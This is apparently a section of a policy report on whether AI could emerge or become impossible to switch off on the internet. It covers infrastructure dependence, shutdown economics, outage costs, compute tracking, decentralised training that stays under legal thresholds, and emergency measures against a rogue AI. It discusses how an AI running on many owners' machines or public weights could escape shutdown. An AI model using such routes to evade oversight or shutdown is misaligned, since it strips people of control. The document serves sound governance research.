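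The internet uses feedback to manage traffic. Routers exchange information about which destinations they can reach, and they redirect traffic when a cable fails. A computer that is sending data slows down when packets go missing and speeds up when they arrive. But this feedback depends on how packets are delivered, not on what they contain. If one computer answers "what is 5 + 7?" with 12 and another answers 13, and both packets arrive in 40 milliseconds, the routers treat both computers the same.

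Other processes on the internet also make lasting changes, and each has its own measure of success.

| Process | What changes | What counts as success |
|---|---|---|
| Routing | Paths and sending speeds | Packets arrive quickly and cheaply |
| Market competition | Prices, products and which companies survive | Customers pay more than the product costs |
| Selection among programs | Which programs are common | A program spreads and escapes deletion |
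| Recommendation systems | The parameters of a model | Users click, watch or buy |

Market competition comes closest to rewarding general ability, because customers will pay for useful intelligence. Heylighen described the market as a control system with nobody in charge, in which a shortage raises the price and producers respond by making more. But when customers want intelligence, companies respond by hiring researchers and training models, so a superintelligence produced this way would be built deliberately.

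An older suggestion is that intelligence could arise through selection among programs. Salon (1997) described the historian George Dyson's idea of code that moves between machines, mutating and reshaping itself as demand changes. Natural selection needs copies that vary and pass on their differences, but computers normally copy programs exactly, and a random change to a program usually breaks it. Computer viruses spread, but selection favours those that copy themselves and avoid removal, which takes far less than general intelligence.

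Blind selection could also need an enormous amount of computation. Cotra's median estimate based on all the brain activity in evolutionary history was 10⁴¹ FLOP. At their total speed in March 2026, the world's AI chips would take about 160 billion years to perform that many operations. As Bostrom pointed out, selection guided by people could be much faster, but it would then be a design method.

Recommendation systems have a real learning signal, because they adjust their parameters according to what millions of people do, and people's habits change in response. Schneider argues that this loop favours emotional material because such material keeps users on the site longer. A system trained this way could become very good at predicting and influencing people, which is a dangerous but narrow ability. Its owner chose the goal and pays for the training, so any unexpected behaviour would come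 from a system that somebody built on purpose.

### Learning without a reward

The best reply to Carroll's objection is that some networks can improve without natural selection, a designer or an overall measure of success. Buckley, Lewens and colleagues (2024), in *Natural Induction*, demonstrated this with simulated networks whose connections slowly give way under stress. A standard formula for the stress, or energy, in a network of this general kind is:

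E = −Σ wᵢⱼsᵢsⱼ

Each unit *i* has a state, sᵢ, of +1 or −1, and the sum covers every pair of units. The connection wᵢⱼ is positive if units *i* and *j* "should" match and negative if they should differ. A pair lowers the energy if it satisfies its connection and raises it otherwise. Often no arrangement satisfies every pair, so finding a very low energy can be hard.

The process repeats three steps:

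1. A disturbance scrambles the units' states.
2. The units settle into an arrangement that satisfies many of the connections.
3. Each connection shifts slightly to suit that arrangement, which has the same effect as Hebb's rule.

Over many rounds, the network settles more and more often into arrangements with exceptionally low energy. It can also generalise, reaching good arrangements it has never been in. *What can ecosystems learn?* (2015) makes the related argument that selection acting on individual species changes the relationships between them much as Hebb's rule changes a neural network, although nothing selects the ecosystem as a whole.

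Carroll's objection is therefore too strong if it means that only natural selection or a designer can produce learning. But a network of this kind learns to relieve its own internal stresses. On the internet, the obvious stress is congestion, and the connections do give way slowly, because operators add capacity to busy routes. This process could make the internet better at carrying traffic. To become generally intelligent, the internet would need stresses that corresponded to problems in science, language, planning and everything else people do, and congestion does not depend on whether a scientific theory is true.

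### Processing information, pursuing goals and being conscious

The internet processes information, as a pocket calculator does, but it is harder to tell whether the internet as a whole pursues goals. *Agentic AI Needs a Systems Theory* (2025) proposes testing a system on how well it acts towards a goal, models the outcomes of its actions, and adapts when the same actions start to have different outcomes. A system made of simple parts could score highly, but according to the paper, people would have to design or encourage the conditions for this.

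The internet does poorly on this test. Its routers find a new path when a cable breaks, but they have no model of the world in which delivering a message matters. A market does better because it can restore the supply of bread after a bad harvest without a central plan, although the farmers, bakers and traders still do the forecasting and planning.

A group's goals and abilities can also develop separately. *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (2025) distinguishes the emergence of dangerous capabilities in a group from that of dangerous goals. A group might behave as though it had an aim that none of its members shared, yet be bad at achieving it. An unplanned superintelligence would need great ability, and to try to take control it would also need goals of its own.

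A network would not need to be conscious, meaning to have experiences, to become superintelligent or an autonomous global brain. Bostrom defines superintelligence by performance, and Schneider's definition of an autonomous global brain does not require beliefs or desires. A conscious internet might be harmless. Koch suggested that it might lack survival instincts and be "utterly naive to the world".

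A common objection to machine consciousness does not limit how intelligent a machine could be. Science 2.0 repeats the philosopher John Searle's point that a computer simulation of photosynthesis produces no sugar, so a simulation of a brain might produce no experience. Even if this is right, a computer that correctly simulates a mathematician's reasoning still produces a valid proof.

### How AI agents change the odds

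Without AI agents, unplanned superintelligence on the internet is so unlikely that it adds almost nothing to the risk from deliberate AI development. More computers and faster links would not change this, because they would not cause the network to become better at thinking.

The missing learning signal matters much less in a network of AI agents. Each agent's model already has general abilities from training. If clients pay the agents that do the best work, and agents remember which partners were reliable, the whole network can improve at many kinds of tasks without a central plan. The patchwork AGI described earlier might form this way.

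*Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) uses the term "emergent collective agency" for groups that develop capabilities or goals no single agent has. It describes the risk as greatest in open environments that respond to agents' actions, where agents stay active for a long time and develop their own norms. It cites research in which groups of language models, with nobody in charge, settled on shared conventions and developed strong collective biases. *Emergent Risks in Generative Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) found that agents competing for scarce resources can also settle into harmful group patterns, even though each agent acts sensibly from its own point of view.

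Given these results, unplanned group behaviour is likely wherever many agents interact. The results are much weaker evidence for unplanned superintelligence, because agents can form a shared convention or start a price war with only the abilities they already have.

A market of agents would also learn slowly compared with a training run. Training DeepSeek-V3 took about 235,000 updates to the model. A market that reallocated business among its agents once a day would need more than 640 years to make as many adjustments. The two kinds of adjustment are not equivalent, but the gap suggests that a developer who deliberately trains for general ability will probably reach superintelligence first. A network of agents could still become superintelligent without anyone planning it if its members were already close, but most of its ability would then have come from the developers who trained them.

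Researchers could test whether a network has a goal as a group by disrupting it. Suppose a group of trading agents keeps prices high, although no agent was told to. If researchers block the agents' usual method and prices fall and stay low, the high prices were probably a side effect of that method. If the agents repeatedly find new ways to push prices back up, the group is behaving as though it has a goal. This test on the open internet would require records from many companies, because no single owner can see the whole network.

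## How dependence on computing raises the cost of shutdown

Infrastructure dependence is the condition in which essential services would fail if certain computing systems stopped. People who are able to switch off such a system may decide not to because the outage would hurt them too much. This can happen even if the system is neither hostile nor intelligent. A bank that cannot pay anyone without its payment software already has this problem, even though the software has no goals.

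### From Butler to Bill Joy

In his 1863 letter to The Press, Butler took the impossibility of destroying every machine as proof that people already served machines. He thought machines also depended on people to build, feed and repair them, so he expected them to treat people kindly, much as people treat horses and dogs.

Butler did not intend the chapter on machines in *Erewhon* as a serious forecast. In *From Samuel Butler 11 May 1872*, a letter to Charles Darwin, he explained that it only showed how a little ingenuity and distortion could defend an absurd proposition. His reasoning also has a gap, because people who cannot give up all machines may still be able to stop any particular one.

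The mathematician Norbert Wiener took Butler's warning more seriously. In *Some Moral and Technical Consequences of Automation*, Wiener (1960) rejected the common assumption that people can interfere with a machine at any time because they made it. His reason was speed, not dependence. A machine may act on information faster than people can follow, so "we may not know, until too late, when to turn it off". He imagined a bottle factory programmed for maximum output, whose owner could stop production at any time but goes bankrupt because he learns six months too late that he should have.

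Wiener came closer to the dependence argument in a later interview with U.S. News & World Report, *Machines Smarter Than Men?*, where he called the danger "essentially intellectual laziness".

The best-known modern version of this argument appeared in *Why the future doesn't need us* (Joy, 2000), an essay for Wired magazine. Bill Joy, the chief scientist of the computer company Sun Microsystems, quoted a passage he had found in a book by Ray Kurzweil. In that passage's scenario, machines can do everything better than people, and people let them make more and more decisions because the results are better. Eventually, the decisions that keep society running become too complex for people to make, and people have drifted into such dependence that switching the machines off "would amount to suicide".

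Theodore Kaczynski, the Unabomber, wrote the passage. His bombs killed three people and gravely injured one of Joy's friends. Joy called his actions murderous and criminally insane, but saw some merit in the reasoning. The passage starts from machines that surpass people at everything, but its conclusion requires only that people have lost every other way of getting food, power and medicine.

Joy also put his worries to the computer designer Danny Hillis, who tried to reassure him that people would merge with robots gradually and get used to the changes. Later writers worry that if people get used to gradual change, there may be no moment at which anyone objects.

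### Gradual disempowerment

Hendrycks, Mazeika and Woodside (2023), in *An Overview of Catastrophic AI Risks*, describe a "gradual slide into dependence", in which people hand over tasks for convenience and then lose the knowledge needed to take them back. They also argue that if AI systems become part of power grids or the internet, many people may not want an easy way to deactivate them, because an accidental shutdown would be dangerous. Natural selection would then favor systems that are hard to remove, since they last longer and spread further. Dependence can grow in this way even if no person or machine is trying to increase it.

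*Gradual Disempowerment*, by Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025), gives the fullest version of this argument. They argue that economies, governments and cultures serve people both because people steer them deliberately, by voting and choosing what to buy, and because these systems need human work and thought. In the United States, consumer spending makes up about 70 per cent of economic output, and about 60 per cent of output pays for labour. A government that needs its citizens as taxpayers, soldiers and officials has a practical reason to educate them and keep their support.

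If AI replaces most human work, this second reason disappears. Workers lose income and so have less influence as consumers. A state that raises most of its taxes from AI companies needs its citizens' cooperation less. Losing influence in one area also weakens people's defences in another, for example when companies enriched by automation use their money to influence the law. Institutions would need people less even as people relied more on machines, which would remove the mutual dependence that Butler found reassuring.

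Kulveit and colleagues distinguish relative from absolute disempowerment. In relative disempowerment, people may be richer than ever but have little say over where the economy is heading. In absolute disempowerment, they struggle to meet basic needs because AI systems outbid them for land, energy and raw materials. Both outcomes require AI that can compete with people in almost every role, but neither requires a sudden jump in ability or a plot by AI systems.

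Competition drives the process, because companies that keep close human oversight may lose business to faster rivals that do not. Similarly, Growiec and Prettner (2026) argue in *The Economics of p(doom)* that once AI outperforms people at every economically valuable task, relying on slow human decisions would hold back the whole economy, so people would have a constant incentive to stop relying on them. They expect the resulting transfer of control to be irreversible, because AI's abilities would keep growing faster than people's.

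The weakest step in this argument is from losing work to losing influence. Retired people do not work, yet they vote, own property and often have considerable political power. Kulveit and colleagues could answer that pensioners live in countries that still need workers, so their example is weak evidence about a country that needs none. No modern country has been in that position, which makes the claim hard to test.

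Researchers also disagree about how crises along the way would affect society. *Why do we need social singularity?* (2026) criticises gradual scenarios for assuming that AI progress continues uninterrupted while people lose power. Crises that interrupt progress might also prompt people to rebuild their defences. *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (2025) describes the opposite, with many smaller disruptions wearing down society's resilience until one critical event causes a catastrophe. Which outcome is more likely depends largely on whether organisations learn from each failure or only fix the immediate problem.

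### How dependence builds up

Dependence on a single system can develop in four steps. Suppose an electricity company starts using an AI system to balance supply and demand on its grid.

1. The company adopts the system because it is cheaper and more accurate than the staff in the control room. Other companies do the same to keep their costs down.
2. Manual skill and spare equipment disappear. Experienced controllers retire, the company trains no replacements, and it sells the old control equipment.
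3. Other services come to rely on the system. Telephone networks, water pumps and card payments all need the electricity that it balances.
4. Switching the system off now harms the people who would have to give the order. The company loses income, and its managers lose the telephones they would use to organise repairs.

Losing trained staff and working equipment does the most to make shutdown harder, because a company that still has them can return to manual control. This loss may begin before the technology is ready. Kulveit and colleagues describe "anticipatory disinvestment", in which companies and workers stop investing in skills that they expect AI to replace, making replacement more likely.

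The third step can turn a local failure into a widespread one. In *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?*, a conceptual analysis published in October, Sienicki and Sienicki (2026) describe how this might happen: a communications failure slows the emergency response, which delays repairs and so prolongs the communications failure. They stress that connections alone do not make a failure spread, since spare capacity, alternative suppliers and emergency procedures can stop it. Their paper identifies what would have to go wrong at each stage but does not estimate how likely that is.

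Backups help much less if they rely on the same service as the main system. Suppose a main system and its backup are each down 1 per cent of the time. If their failures are independent, both are down 0.01 per cent of the time, or about 53 minutes a year. If both also need the same login service, and that service is down 0.5 per cent of the time, users lose both systems for at least 43.8 hours a year.

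### When a shutdown is worth its cost

A simple rule shows how dependence affects the decision. Shut the system down only if:

p × H > C

Under this rule, shutting down the system is justified when *pH* > *C*, where *p* is the probability that the system will cause serious harm if it keeps running, *H* is the size of that harm, and *C* is the cost of the outage. The rule assumes that a shutdown would prevent the harm completely. Equivalently, *p* must be greater than *C*/*H*.

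The figures below are invented. They show what happens when the outage becomes a hundred times as expensive but the possible harm stays the same.

| | Little dependence | Heavy dependence |
|---|---|---|
| Cost of the outage (C) | $1 billion | $100 billion |
| Possible harm (H) | $1 trillion | $1 trillion |
| Probability needed to justify shutdown | 0.1% | 10% |

When people depend little on computing, a warning with only a 1 in 1,000 chance of being right can justify a shutdown, but when they depend on it heavily, that chance would have to be about 1 in 10. Evidence strong enough to meet the higher threshold may arrive only after the harm has begun, which makes Wiener's problem of knowing when to act much worse.

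Dependence may also increase the possible harm, since a faulty system can do more damage when more services rely on it. If the cost of an outage (*C*) rises a hundredfold and the harm from leaving the system on (*H*) rises tenfold, the probability of harm needed to justify a shutdown rises to 1 per cent, rather than the 10 per cent it would reach if *H* stayed the same. If both rise by the same factor, that probability does not change. Dependence therefore makes a shutdown harder to justify only if it raises *C* faster than *H*.

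The probability of disaster that justifies a shutdown also depends on who decides. Suppose a company would bear the whole cost of a $1 billion outage but only a hundredth of the cost of a $1 trillion disaster. The company would lose $10 billion in the disaster, so a shutdown is worthwhile for it only if the probability of disaster reaches 10 per cent. For society as a whole, the threshold is 0.1 per cent. In this case, leaving the decision to the company raises the threshold as much as a hundredfold rise in dependence would.

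If the possible harm is permanent loss of human control, *H* may be so large that even a small probability justifies a very damaging outage. Dependence would then have little effect on whether people should shut the system down, but it could still make them less willing to do so, because the losses from an outage are immediate and certain, while experts disagree about the danger.

### What outages have cost

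Accidental failures give the best evidence of how harmful it is to lose important computer systems. Recovery times in the table run from the start of each failure.

| Failure | Scale | Recovery |
|---|---|---|
| CrowdStrike update, 19 July 2024 | About 8.5 million Windows computers | Faulty update withdrawn in 78 minutes; about 99% of computers back within ten days |
| Amazon Web Services, 20 October 2025 | More than 17 million reports of problems from users | About 15 hours |
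| ChatGPT, Claude and Grok, 3 September 2026 | More than 35,000 complaints about ChatGPT in the United States | Within several hours |

CrowdStrike, a security company, sent out a faulty update that made Windows computers crash whenever they started. Withdrawing the update did not help computers that had already crashed, because most could not stay on long enough to download a correction. Technicians had to repair many one at a time. Microsoft estimated that the failure affected fewer than 1 per cent of Windows computers, but these included machines at airlines, hospitals and banks. The insurance company Parametrix estimated the direct losses of the 500 largest US companies, excluding Microsoft, at $5.4 billion.

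The damage depended heavily on preparation. Delta Air Lines cancelled about 7,000 flights over five days and estimated its losses at $500 million, while other large US airlines recovered much sooner.

The Amazon failure began when two automated programs interfered with each other and erased the internet address of a database service in Virginia. Engineers restored the address in under three hours. But the system that starts new servers relied on the same database and had built up such a backlog that full recovery took about twelve more hours. Restarting a large network can therefore take far longer than fixing the original fault.

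AI services have become important enough for their failures to make international news. Xinhua's *Major U.S. AI platforms hit by near-simultaneous outages* (2026) reports that ChatGPT, Claude and Grok all failed on the morning of 3 September. OpenAI fixed a routing error after 34 minutes, but a second disruption followed. Some Grok services were down for about three and a half hours. Tiwari's *Global AI Blackout* (2026) reports 35,000 complaints, and also counts 2,800 about ChatGPT in India.

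Short failures of this kind are common. Outage.Report's *Is ChatGPT down?*, a tracking page, listed 22 ChatGPT incidents in the twelve months to that day, averaging about an hour each and totalling about 22 and a half hours. ChatGPT was therefore available more than 99.7 per cent of the time. Users evidently coped with losing it for an hour or two, but coping would be much harder if hospitals or power companies relied on the same models to operate.

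Haranas (2026) reports in *The 10 Biggest Cloud Outages Of 2026* that a Microsoft outage in November 2026 affected at least hundreds of thousands of users, including police departments, schools and governments. OpenAI was also affected, so the companies that supply AI depend on other companies' computers too.

Surveys suggest that outages are becoming more expensive. *The 10 Biggest Cloud Outages Of 2026 (So Far)* (Millward, 2026) cites a finding by the software company Splunk that the world's 2,000 largest companies each lose an average of $300 million a year to unplanned outages, 50 per cent more than two years earlier. At that rate, costs would take about 23 years to rise a hundredfold.

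These estimates are rough. Splunk puts the cost of downtime at up to $900,000 an hour, while the software company New Relic gives an average of $1.85 million for a serious outage, as Haranas reports. At Splunk's hourly rate, losing $300 million a year would take 333 hours of downtime, or about two weeks. That is plausible only if the total includes many partial failures. Both companies also sell tools that monitor computer systems, so they benefit when outages look expensive.

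Deliberate national internet shutdowns are a closer comparison. Egypt's government cut off almost all internet access for five days during mass protests in early 2011, and the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development estimated the direct cost at $90 million or more. In 2016 the consultancy Deloitte estimated that a shutdown would cost a highly connected country $23.6 million a day for every 10 million people. Such a country with 100 million people would lose $236 million a day, or about $7 billion in a month if the daily cost stayed the same. The Brookings Institution, a research group, counted 81 short shutdowns in the year to June 2016 and estimated their total cost at $2.4 billion.

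Governments have therefore repeatedly switched off a network people relied on, despite the consequences. This counts against the strongest version of the dependence argument, in which people have no practical choice but to keep the system running. But these governments mostly cut public access to the internet and left the computers behind it running. Banks, power companies and the state could often keep using their private systems.

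### What short failures reveal about long ones

Brief accidental outages often reveal hidden dependencies. Before the outage of October 2025, few of Amazon's customers had reason to know that their services relied on one database address in Virginia. Outages also show which services fail first, how long a restart takes and which organisations have working backups. Engineers can use this information to plan a deliberate shutdown.

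Hourly estimates of outage costs are a poor guide to the cost of a shutdown lasting weeks or months. At New Relic's average rate, a company would lose about $1.3 billion in 30 days. A company with yearly sales of $500 million would need more than two and a half years to sell that much, so multiplying the hourly cost by the number of hours cannot be right.

The harm done by each day of a long outage could rise or fall over time. In the first hours, customers may postpone purchases, and hospitals can use the medicines in stock. After a few weeks, stocks run out, companies fail and their suppliers lose income, so each extra day may do more harm than the last. But the daily harm may also fall as people adapt. Shops can take cash, and staff can relearn manual methods if somebody still knows them and the equipment still exists.

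The people in charge of a deliberate shutdown can choose the time, warn hospitals and switch off the least important services first. Accidents come without warning, so estimates based on them may overstate the harm a deliberate shutdown would do on its first day.

Other differences make a deliberate shutdown harder. After an accident, almost everyone works to restore the system, but in a deliberate shutdown the authorities would have to keep it off while companies and the public demanded its return. An accident also usually hits one supplier, so customers can turn to others, while a shutdown meant to stop a dangerous type of AI might have to cover every supplier. No outage so far has tested how long people would tolerate a shutdown that broad.

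### Making shutdown cheaper

Sienicki and Sienicki identify three conditions for a simple off switch to work:

- people recognise the danger in time;
- they can trace it to components they can reach;
- they can interrupt it without creating a greater hazard.

A single model on known hardware can meet all three conditions, and they accept that switching it off is then a practical safeguard. Wiener's bottle factory fails the first condition, and reaching the components mainly requires finding and controlling the machines. Dependence threatens the third condition, because an organisation may have the legal authority and physical access to stop a system but no acceptable way to manage without it.

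Druzin, Boute and Ramsden (2025) argue in *Confronting Catastrophic Risk* that if AI becomes part of power grids, communications and the financial system, shutting it down might be impossible without disrupting civilisation. That could be true of a sudden and complete shutdown, but the argument is much less convincing for a gradual or partial one, or for a society that has prepared.

A partial shutdown may remove much of the danger while causing only a small part of the disruption of a full one. Operators can pause training new models without interrupting existing services. They can also remove a model's access to bank accounts and control systems, return to an older version if it does not have the same fault, or keep the model running only for hospitals and emergency services.

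In the example of heavy dependence, a full shutdown costs $100 billion and, if there is no partial option, is worthwhile when the probability of harm is above 10 per cent. A partial shutdown that costs $5 billion and prevents 60 per cent of the expected harm is worthwhile above about 0.8 per cent. Extending it to a full shutdown would cost another $95 billion and prevent the remaining 40 per cent, which is worthwhile only above about 24 per cent. Operators could therefore respond to weak evidence with a partial shutdown and keep the full one for stronger evidence.

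Fallback systems reduce the cost of the outage itself. Sienicki and Sienicki recommend independent alternatives, staff who keep their expertise and tested procedures for switching to them. These cost money every year, even if nobody uses them. If there is a 1 per cent chance each year of needing a long shutdown, and a fallback would cut the cost of that shutdown from $100 billion to $10 billion, the fallback is worth up to $900 million a year. A company under pressure from cheaper rivals may still refuse to pay, particularly if most of the savings would go to other people. Regulators could solve this by requiring every company in an industry to keep a fallback.

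Fallbacks also have to be safe from whatever caused the original failure. In 2026 drones disrupted an Amazon data centre in the Middle East, and customers' work began moving elsewhere, according to coverage that Haranas links to. A distant fallback would help against a physical attack like this, but not against a faulty program that runs at every site.

An organisation that rehearses a shutdown and restart can find and fix problems in its plans before an emergency. The CrowdStrike failure showed that computers may be unable to receive a repair over the network, and the Amazon failure showed that a backlog can delay a restart for hours. An afternoon's exercise cannot show whether staff could keep a hospital running by hand for a month, so some rehearsals would need to be much longer.

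Lawmakers have begun to address both the ability to shut AI systems down and the harm a shutdown could cause. Druzin and colleagues quote the European Union's AI Act, which requires that people overseeing high-risk systems can bring them to a halt "in a safe state". California's SB 1047, which the governor vetoed in September 2024, would have required developers to be able to shut a model down fully and promptly, while taking into account the risk of disrupting critical infrastructure. Developers could have used that risk as a reason to delay a shutdown.

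The most important reply is that a society can depend on computing without depending on any one AI system. Modern societies could not manage for long without the computers that handle payments, telephone calls and electricity, but most of those computers run ordinary programs that would keep working if people shut down a particular AI model. Butler treated all machines as one group, so giving up one seemed to mean giving up all of them.

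Using several AI suppliers also makes it easier to stop one of them, although suppliers may share equipment. ChatGPT, Claude and Grok all had outages on 3 September 2026, so a customer who used them as backups for one another could have lost all three. Xinhua reports that SpaceXAI, which runs Grok, apologised to the "compute partners" affected by a failure at its Memphis site. No public information confirms that the three outages had a common cause.

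AI could also become harder to separate from other computing. Hendrycks and colleagues warn that AI may help build infrastructure so complicated that only AI can operate it. Companies could let AI agents write and maintain the programs behind payments and electricity, and employ nobody else who understands them. If the agents were then stopped, the programs might keep running for a while, but at the first serious fault the companies would have to choose between a long outage and switching the agents back on.

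## Whether the machines could be found and switched off

If people decided to shut down an AI system and accepted the consequences, they could almost certainly do it while the system ran only in a few large data centres. It would be much harder to stop a system that ran on machines belonging to thousands of owners, or a model whose weights (its parameters) were public, because anyone with a copy of the weights can run the model on suitable chips.

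| Where the system runs | What people must locate | Who has authority over it |
|---|---|---|
| A few large sites | The buildings, and the chips inside that run the model | The sites' owners, the developer and the host governments |
| Anywhere, because the weights are public | Every set of chips running a copy | Each machine's owner, but nobody can recall the downloaded files |
| Many owners' machines at once | Enough machines to stop the rest from carrying on | Hundreds or thousands of owners, under many governments |

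A system that spread to other people's computers without permission would also belong in the last row.

The leading commercial models are closest to the first row, though several companies share authority over them. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Owners* reports that OpenAI and Anthropic own very few of the chips they use. OpenAI rents mainly from Microsoft, Oracle and CoreWeave, and Anthropic mainly from Amazon and Google. A cloud company could therefore cut the power even if the developer refused to shut a model down. But the large cloud companies also offer these models to their own customers, so stopping one model everywhere would require orders to several companies.

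### How concentrated AI computing is

Epoch AI estimates that five American companies (Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle) owned about 71 per cent of the world's AI computing power at the end of 2025, up from 63 per cent in early 2024. Chinese companies owned just over 5 per cent, not counting smuggled chips. The governments of the United States and China therefore have legal power over the owners of about three quarters of the total, although some of these companies' chips are in other countries.

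Rental agreements for data centres are often secret, so officials cannot tell which models run in a data centre just by knowing who owns it. They would need the cloud companies' records to stop one model and leave the others running.

Large sites are hard to hide because their chips give off so much heat. Epoch AI looks in satellite images for cooling equipment, rows of backup generators and an electrical substation, which together distinguish an AI data centre from a warehouse. Local permits often show how many generators a site has. By 3 December 2026, Epoch AI had found sites holding an estimated 46 per cent (range 30 to 79 per cent) of the world's AI computing power. Its researchers used mostly public sources, but a government could also demand electricity records and send inspectors.

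*How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) estimates that satellites can reliably detect sites only above about 10 megawatts, enough for roughly 10,000 H100 chips. It also reports that Epoch AI could not trace about 3.4 million H100-equivalents to China or to any of the large owners it tracks. Many of these belong to publicly known smaller companies, but the total is more than twice the size of Colossus 2, so some could be at hidden sites.

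Tracking chips may work better than searching for buildings. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024) recommends tracking chips because very few companies can make them. The Dutch company ASML makes all the machines that print the finest circuits, and the Taiwanese company TSMC makes almost all the most advanced processors. Inspectors could start counting chips and installing cameras immediately if governments let them in.

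Switching off a known site is simple by comparison. Koopmanschap and Barten point out that an operator can cut the power to every chip in a site from a single point. Somebody would also have to stop the backup generators, which keep the chips running when the grid fails.

### Public weights and the "no off-switch" problem

Once a developer has published a model's weights, no order to the developer can remove the copies. Kryś, Sharma and Egan (2025) argue in *Distributed and Decentralised Training* that this matters less than it seems, because running a model on a large scale still takes specialised chips, typically in central clusters that authorities can act against.

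That would end mass use of a public model, but not all use. DeepSeek-V3, whose weights are public, would fit in the memory of 17 H100 chips, so three ordinary eight-chip servers would be enough, and satellites would not detect them.

Kryś and colleagues are more worried about networks with no central operator. In a peer-to-peer network, the machines coordinate directly, check each other's work with cryptographic proofs and reorganise when one drops out. There would be no company to tell to shut the network down and no main building to close. Developers of decentralised AI call this the "no off-switch" problem, and Kryś and colleagues found no clear solution.

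No training network had reached that point by July 2025, and the large runs of 2026 still had central parts. Pluralis, for example, could have stopped its run by switching off its own machines, which handled the first and last stages.

Developers are also working on ways to run finished models without a central operator, which matters more for shutdown than training them that way. Delays between machines would make such a system slow. If ten machines each held a tenth of the model's layers and each transfer between machines took 50 milliseconds, the model could add only two tokens a second to a chain of reasoning. The network could work on many tasks at once, but it would be bad at anything urgent.

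Decentralisation makes these networks hard to stop, and it also attracts their supporters, who don't want a few companies to control AI. Kryś and colleagues take no position on whether decentralised AI is good or bad overall.

### Could somebody train a large model in secret?

In *Does Distributed Training Undermine Compute Governance?*, Rahman (2026) estimated how much a developer could achieve by splitting its chips into groups too small to attract attention. Rahman works at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), whose researchers have proposed a treaty to prevent superintelligence. The treaty would ban training runs above 10²⁴ FLOP and require owners to register any cluster more powerful than 16 H100s.

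In the model, the developer keeps every cluster just below that limit. The clusters exchange data over connections of 100 megabits per second, with a delay of a tenth of a second, and training can last up to 740 days. The formula for the result is:

useful compute = *C* × η × χ

Here *C* is the number of operations the chips perform. The factor η accounts for losses from splitting up the work, mostly because copies of the model drift apart between exchanges. The factor χ is a penalty for training a model too small for its compute budget, since each cluster has little memory. With 34 clusters, η is 0.37 and χ is 0.63, so less than a quarter of the operations count towards the quality of the model.

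| Legal threshold crossed | Clusters needed | Cost of hardware | Equivalent run in one place (FLOP) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10²⁴ FLOP, MIRI's proposed treaty | 2 | $1.6 million | 1.3 × 10²⁴ |
| 10²⁵ FLOP, the EU's AI Act | 34 | $31 million | 6.4 × 10²⁴ |
| 10²⁶ FLOP, California's SB 53 | 4,706 | $3.8 billion | 2.1 × 10²⁵ |

Crossing the European or Californian thresholds triggers safety duties, not a ban. Rahman concludes that distributed training can cross every existing or proposed threshold and produce models as capable as current frontier models.

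There is good evidence that training over the internet could cross the lowest threshold, since Covenant-72B had already used about half of 10²⁴ FLOP this way. The claim about frontier models does not fit Rahman's figures. Even the $3.8 billion network would only match a centralized training run of 2.1 × 10²⁵ FLOP, about 1/45 of the compute used to train GPT-6 Astra. The largest cases are the least certain, because Rahman extrapolates from experiments with at most 16 copies of a model to as many as 250 times that number.

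The largest network would also be hard to keep secret. It would need about 75,000 chips at more than 4,700 sites, and anyone who installed or repaired them could report it. Rahman therefore recommends a register of chips, rewards for whistleblowers and inspections at short notice, but expects monitoring internet traffic to help little. Limiting the memory of each unregistered cluster would raise the cost of a 10²⁵ FLOP model by about half. Rahman rates whistleblower programmes as highly effective against private groups but not against governments, which can hide a project inside their own borders.

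Inspectors would have time to find a training run that lasts up to two years. But they would have to raid many sites at once, because newer training methods can carry on without some of the machines.

### Emergency measures

Many of the tools for an orderly halt already exist. In *Technical Requirements for Halting Dangerous AI Activities*, another MIRI paper, Barnett, Scher and Abecassis (2025) graded measures by how ready the technology is. Tracking chip shipments, inspecting data centres, restricting what a known data centre can do and closing chip factories got the top grade. Chips that report their own location and controls on home computers got the lowest. The grades do not cover whether governments would agree to use these measures.

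For emergencies, Barnett and colleagues list four kinds of measure:

- Investigators trace the hardware a dangerous system runs on, for example through its internet address. This does little collateral damage, but may be impossible if the system runs on many personal computers.
- Cloud companies, banks and online job sites check that their customers are real people. This costs ordinary users time and privacy.
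- Authorities shut down the data centres involved, which also cuts off every other customer there. If the system runs elsewhere, they might have to black out parts of the electricity grid.
- Operators build automatic cut-offs into stock markets, power grids and supply chains. These limit the damage but interrupt normal business, and they do not stop the AI.

People would have to identify the right system before they could switch it off. *Infinite Potential*, a paper from the American research organisation RAND, describes crisis exercises held there in which participants advised the US president during a simulated global cyberattack by AI agents. A key need that emerged was to identify correctly who or what was behind the attack.

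*Evaluating Select Global Technical Options for Countering a Rogue AI* (Vermeer, 2025), another RAND paper, examines what the United States could do alone and at short notice if a system that threatened humanity were already running on computers around the world.

| Option | Side effects | Why it might fail |
|---|---|---|
| Nuclear explosions at high altitude, whose electromagnetic pulse damages electronics | Ruined power grids and communications, and possible nuclear retaliation | Buildings shield the computers inside them |
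| A global internet shutdown | Severe disruption to finance, public safety and industry | The network has too many alternative routes |
| AI tools that use up the system's computing resources or hunt it down | The tools could themselves escape control | A tool that people can control may be too restricted to win |

One nuclear explosion would produce a strong electromagnetic pulse over only about 100,000 square kilometres, so covering a tenth of the world's land would take about 150 explosions. The pulses would also destroy the power and communications that people would need to fight the AI if it survived on protected equipment.

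An internet shutdown would also be incomplete. Operators could disable the directory that turns website names into numerical addresses, since nine of the twelve organisations that run its central servers are headquartered in the United States. Most lookups would probably fail after a day, but an AI could use the numerical addresses directly. Physically cutting the network would involve more than 1,000 exchange points and hundreds of undersea cables. Even a successful shutdown would only contain the AI, and people would then have to remove it without using the internet.

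Vermeer concludes that existing tools are unlikely to be reliable against such a system, so governments should plan together in advance and focus on prevention. This pessimism applies to the case in the last row of the first table. Vermeer deliberately left out local measures, such as cutting power to data centres, but thought they would probably be better whenever people can identify the targets.

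### Machines' dependence on people

The journalist Timothy B. Lee has argued that machines could not easily do without people, who supply their power, repair them and build their replacements. In 2023, Blake Richards and his co-authors similarly suggested that a superintelligence would want to preserve humanity because it would need people as much as people need the plants that produce oxygen.

AI hardware needs frequent maintenance. While training its Llama 3.1 model on 16,384 H100 chips, Meta recorded 419 hardware failures in 54 days, about one every three hours. *Could Underwater Data Centers Pose a Risk to AI Treaty Verification?* (2026) identifies the need for hands-on maintenance as the main obstacle to training large models under the sea.

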